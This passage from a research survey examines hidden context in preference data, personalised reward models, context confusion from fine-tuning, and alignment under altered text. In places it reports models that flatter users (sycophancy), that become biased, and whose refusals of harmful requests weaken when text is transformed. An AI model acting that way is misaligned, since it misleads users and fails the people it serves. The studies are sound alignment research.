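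Most preference data don't record the annotator's situation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as information that affects people's judgements but is not given to the model that learns from those judgements. It can be the annotator's identity, their instructions, or even the day of the week.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning it brings an average gain of 3.2 points, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour the response that omits it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.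 More comparisons won't correct this, because each one records only which response the user preferred, not by how much. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

They also prove that training under the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses in the data, so the ranking of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators are experts, who rank a technical answer first, a plain answer second and a rambling one last. The other 40 per cent are beginners, who rank the plain answer first, the rambling one second and the technical one last. If the data compare only the technical and plain answers, the technical one wins 60 per cent of the time and ranks first. If annotators compare all three equally often, the technical answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons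 and the plain answer wins 70 per cent (40 against the technical answer and 100 against the rambling one). The model now ranks the plain answer first, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response, it does no such damage, and the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. This noise assumption fails in the Pell Grant example, where the disagreement is about one particular piece of advice.

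HH-RLHF, the dataset Lee and In used to train PALC, has a hidden context. Annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but a model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the standard as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model's preferences matched the annotators' helpfulness judgments and how often it gave the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt the higher score.

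| Training data | Agreement on helpfulness (%) | Harmful response preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 72.6 | 52.4 |
| Harmlessness half | 49.5 | 3.7 |
| Both halves | 68.2 | 25.1 |

The combined model kept most of the helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful response far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone.

To detect hidden context, they modified the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, with a mean and a variance. The share of variation that the text itself explains is then

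r² = Var(mean) / (Var(mean) + average variance)

This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the combined data. A second version of the model gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the absolute figures mean little, but the share drops in both versions. In the second version, ranking responses by a score near the bottom of the predicted range reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13.4 per cent, with 66.2 per cent agreement on helpfulness. PALC's module produces a single correction with no measure of disagreement, so it has no range from which to take a low estimate. A developer could still fit such a reward model and inspect the pairs with the widest predicted ranges before training the module.

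The wording of a prompt often indicates which of the two standards the annotators used, because the harmlessness comparisons concern harmful requests. The module therefore has some information about the standard, but nothing comparable about whether the person asking is a beginner or an expert.

### Learning differences between people

If a dataset records who made each choice, a model can learn how people differ. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each person's ideal response as a point in space and assumes that the person prefers whichever response is closer to it. Suppose the only dimension is how technical a response is, from 0 to 10, with a plain answer at 3 and a technical one at 7. A beginner whose ideal is 2 prefers the plain answer, an expert at 8 prefers the technical one, and someone at 5 is indifferent.

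PAL learns a few prototype ideal points and describes each user as a weighted mixture of them, because learning a separate ideal point for every user would take a lot of data from each one. For example, if the prototypes are at 2 and 8, a single weight can place a user's ideal point anywhere between them. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes and the rest of the model fixed and uses that person's choices to learn only the weights.

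Like logit calibration, PAL can place a small trained network on top of a large model's hidden states. It reportedly achieves accuracy comparable to that of much larger reward models. This suggests that hidden states contain much of the information needed to judge a response, but PAL judges the response only after it is complete. PAL also receives the user's identity as a separate input. A calibration module could do the same, so it would not have to infer from the text who was asking. Developers could train several modules as prototypes and add a mixture of their corrections, with weights chosen for each user.

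Pitis and colleagues wrote profiles of five users, had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses on behalf of each, and tested how well their trained model predicted the choices. Without a profile, the model was right 52.8 per cent of the time on average, but only 31.3 per cent for one user, whose preferences mostly conflicted with the model's defaults. With the true profiles, the average was 80.3 per cent. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred each profile from examples of the user's choices, the average was 63.7 per cent with two examples and 76.2 per cent with 32. The profiles inferred from 32 examples gave about 85 per cent of the improvement that the true profiles gave.

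Other results are less encouraging about learning from choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that a model could not adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences from their choices alone, but could when it also received the time each choice took. A quick choice usually indicates a strong preference, so response times add some information about strength that the choices lack. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave reward models examples of earlier choices in their input. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels in these examples changed few of the predictions that had been correct. The examples helped, but apparently more through their content than through the choices they recorded. Pitis and colleagues' profiles may have worked better because GPT-4 Turbo turned the choices into an explicit description. The five profiles were also synthetic,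 and real people are unlikely to be as consistent.

### One person in different situations

A user's preferences can also change from one conversation to the next. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, describe a researcher who wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. Each of the 756 histories in the CUPID benchmark contains eight earlier conversations with a simulated user, who reveals preferences only through feedback, followed by a new request. The model has to infer which preference applies now and write a response that satisfies it.

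None of the ten models did this well. Kim and colleagues measured inference with the F1 score, which combines the share of inferred details that were correct with the share of true details found. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 55.8 out of 100, and Mistral 7B scored 28.6. Giving the models only the conversations with the relevant context raised these scores to 76.3 and 52.5. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86 per cent relied on a preference from the wrong context. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

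Llama 3.1 405B's responses also suggest that it could follow a user's preference but often failed to find it in the conversation history. On a ten-point scale of how well the response fitted the preference, the model scored 4.9 with the whole history, 7.0 with only the relevant conversations and 8.8 when told the preference directly.

Pitis and colleagues give a formula that separates these two problems. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses, c the actual context and ĉ the context the model assumes. A hat on Δ marks the model's estimate. Then

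|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Suppose the technical answer is better by 2 for an expert. The model would estimate 1.5 if told that the user was an expert, but it misclassifies the user as a beginner and estimates −2. Of its error of 4, 0.5 comes from misjudging what experts prefer and 3.5 comes from misidentifying the context, which more preference data about experts would not fix. Most of the errors in CUPID appear to come from misidentifying the context.

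A correct inference can also do harm if the model applies it everywhere. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this by pairing a situation where a remembered preference should guide the answer with one where the model should set it aside. The main measure is how much more often the model uses the preference in the first situation than in the second. A model that always or never uses it scores 0, and one that always uses it in the first situation and never in the second scores 100. A calibration module that had learned one general style would score close to 0 on such a test, however much people liked the style.

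### What a calibration module would need

A PALC-style module can respond to context only if the context is in the prompt. An application may know from its records that a user is a doctor, but if the prompt doesn't mention it, the frozen model computes the same hidden state for a doctor as for a child. Setting a separate scaling factor γ for each user wouldn't solve this, because γ changes how strongly the correction acts, not which preferences it reflects. A negative γ would reverse all the learned preferences at once, so a user who disliked simple language might lose politeness as well.

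The hidden state must also represent the context clearly when the model chooses a token that depends on it. If the feature is weak, even a very strong correction leads to wrong choices, as the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" showed. CUPID gives reason to expect weak features when the relevant facts are scattered over earlier conversations. A short statement of the current preference in the system instruction should be much easier to detect in the hidden state.

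Finally, the training data must include different contexts, with preferences that vary between them. HH-RLHF offers little such variation. Each example consists of a conversation, two possible final responses and a label. The earlier turns supply some context, but the data do not identify the user, the annotator or the setting in which the assistant will work.

RPR could fill this gap with little effort. Researchers could put the context in the system instruction, train the module on the 10,167 training pairs and test it on the 1,000 pairs with new prompts. Because the frozen model also reads the context, they would need to report the improvement over the frozen model with the same instruction. A fixed bias on each token would be a useful second baseline. If the module beat this baseline only under contexts like those in training, it would have learned particular criteria but not how to use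 context in general.

The frozen model's behaviour also changes with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured how Qwen3-30B ranked 50 outcomes in different deployment contexts. The rankings were similar overall, with an average correlation of 0.95, but 29 outcomes moved by at least five places, or 20 when the model did not use step-by-step reasoning. A correction of the right size in one setting may therefore be too large or too small in another, even if the user's preference is the same.

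### When good examples teach the wrong lesson

Fine-tuning can change how a model represents context, which a calibration module cannot do, but the fine-tuned model may still fail to tell contexts apart. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on answers that were appropriate in one context and found that the behaviour spread to contexts where it was inappropriate.

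They studied three kinds of behaviour, with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each:

- Selection by sex is normal in animal breeding but unfair among job applicants.
- Keeping or sharing data is good practice in research but can violate the privacy of an app's users.
- A factual description of an animal jumping off a cliff is harmless, but advice that treats a similar risk as acceptable for people is not.

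A language model scored answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and a score of 70 or more counted as misaligned. Bakman and colleagues removed the few training answers that it judged misaligned. The table gives the percentage of misaligned test answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
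| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The damage was narrow, as no fine-tuned model gave more than 6.2 per cent misaligned answers on any of three broader tests of alignment. A developer who ran only broad tests like these would probably have released the models.

Bakman and colleagues had deliberately written test questions that resembled the training questions. To see whether shared words explained the effect, they paraphrased the privacy questions. This reduced the misalignment but left it well above its original level, even when they also removed the words with the most influence on the answers. They then looked for the effect in Dolly, an existing dataset of instructions and answers. They picked out 391 examples in which the model properly chooses between options,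 such as which vehicles to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Training on these led to more unfair choices between groups of people than training on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

General safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment. On the privacy task, it remained high even with 4,000 of them, four times the size of the original training data. Adding 50 good answers about users' privacy brought misalignment back to about its original level. Good examples in the prompt also removed nearly all of the effect, except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality. A general instruction to pay attention to context reduced misalignment by up to 6 points on privacy but sometimes increased it on the other tasks. The effective remedies require developers to know which context is at risk.

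Bakman and colleagues' proposed explanation also applies to logit calibration. In the original models, questions about research data and about app users' data had very similar hidden states, so training on one set shifted the states of both in much the same way. They illustrate this with a linear layer, where changing the weights by ΔW changes the output for a hidden state h by ΔW h, so similar hidden states get similar changes. Logit calibration without the ReLU has this form. Suppose two hidden states have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. A single training step on the first state that raises a token's logit by 4 also raises it by 3.6 for the second.

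Freezing the model stops training from shifting the question's hidden states, but it also preserves the similarity that caused the confusion. Bakman and colleagues reduced misalignment in most settings by subtracting part of the average hidden state of the test questions during fine-tuning. The result supports their explanation, but the method again requires knowing the other context in advance. A module could still tell similar states apart if its training data included both contexts and its bottleneck preserved the small difference between the states. Mixing 50 counterexamples into a module's training data would be an easy test, but a module may need more than a model that can change its own representations.

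### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning can generalize well to new questions that resemble the training questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce the distribution of Americans' answers to questions from OpinionQA, one of the surveys on which Kambhatla and colleagues tested their regressions. The study measured the distance between the model's distribution and the public's, where 0 is a perfect match.

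| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned model, new questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

A single temperature is the simplest correction to the logits, and it achieved a little over half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The last row, which uses the best temperature for each question, shows that adjusting the logits can be enough to match fine-tuning here, even without changing the order of the answers. It is not a practical method, because finding those temperatures requires the true answers. A practical method would have to work out the right adjustment from the question, which a module that reads the hidden state might be able to do.

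Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Almost every combination improved on the original model, but by different amounts. The gains on questions about trust in institutions after training on COVID-19 or politics were among the largest. Part of the general improvement may come simply from spreading the answers more evenly, as with Kambhatla and colleagues' regressions. Comparing each result with a single temperature fitted on the same training topic would separate this effect from real transfer.

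The fine-tuned model also did worse on nearly all of the topics shown from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Jo suggests that training on answer letters interfered with how the model used those letters in other multiple-choice tests. A second model, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on MMLU but got worse at creative writing. It stopped partway through about a third of its stories and told jokes without punchlines, probably because it had learned to end its responses early.

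A calibration module could learn the same behaviour by raising the logit of the token that ends a response. Its advantage is that developers can switch it off for other tasks and recover the original model exactly, but they would first have to notice that the task had changed. These results also come from one small model, and the creative writing evidence is 100 responses to each of a few prompts.

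### Same meaning, different form

In the experiments on context, a good model should change its behaviour when the context changes. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested the opposite requirement, that behaviour should stay the same when only the form of the text changes. They altered the text by artificial rules, which took it much further from normal language than a paraphrase would. They adapted Gemini 3 Flash with examples in the prompt and GPT-4.1 mini by fine-tuning, so that both could work with the altered text.

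One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user's stated opinion over the answer the benchmark counts as correct. Another measured bias, using questions that didn't give enough information to choose between two people. Choosing the person who fitted a stereotype counted as biased.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, normal → altered (%) | Biased answers, normal → altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
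| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 → 68.7 | 2.0 → 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0 → 70.3 | 7.3 → 28.7 |

Refusals of harmful requests generally became less reliable too, while performance on ordinary tasks was often affected much less. Each test used 100 examples. For independent samples of that size, the increases in sycophancy are only slightly larger than chance could produce, but the increases in bias are clear.

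Li and colleagues conclude that a model can remain competent on a new form of text without keeping its aligned behaviour. Fine-tuning did not prevent this in GPT-4.1 mini. A calibration module could have the same weakness, because its correction depends on hidden states that change with the form of the text. However, the changes tested were artificial, so they provide little evidence of how well either method would work when a user merely phrases a question differently.

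### Comparing calibration with fine-tuning

None of these experiments tests a calibration module and a fine-tuned model under the same change of context. Jo's comparison comes closest, but its logit correction was a single temperature, and the new questions came from the same survey data as the training questions. DPO did better than PALC in Lee and In's experiment, which used only familiar prompts, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would still do better in new contexts.

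None of these works identifies a deployed system that relies on logit calibration alone. Commercial systems usually receive context through the system prompt, as Pitis and colleagues note, and a developer can combine that prompt with either method.

A fair comparison would train a calibration module and a LoRA adapter on the same preference pairs, starting from the same model. Researchers could use the RPR pairs to measure whether each method follows a stated context, and Bakman and colleagues' questions to measure whether it carries a behaviour into a context where it doesn't belong. They should first match the two methods on familiar prompts, for example by adjusting γ and the adapter's strength until both have the same win rate against the original model. Otherwise one method might cause less harm in new contexts only because its correction is weaker everywhere.
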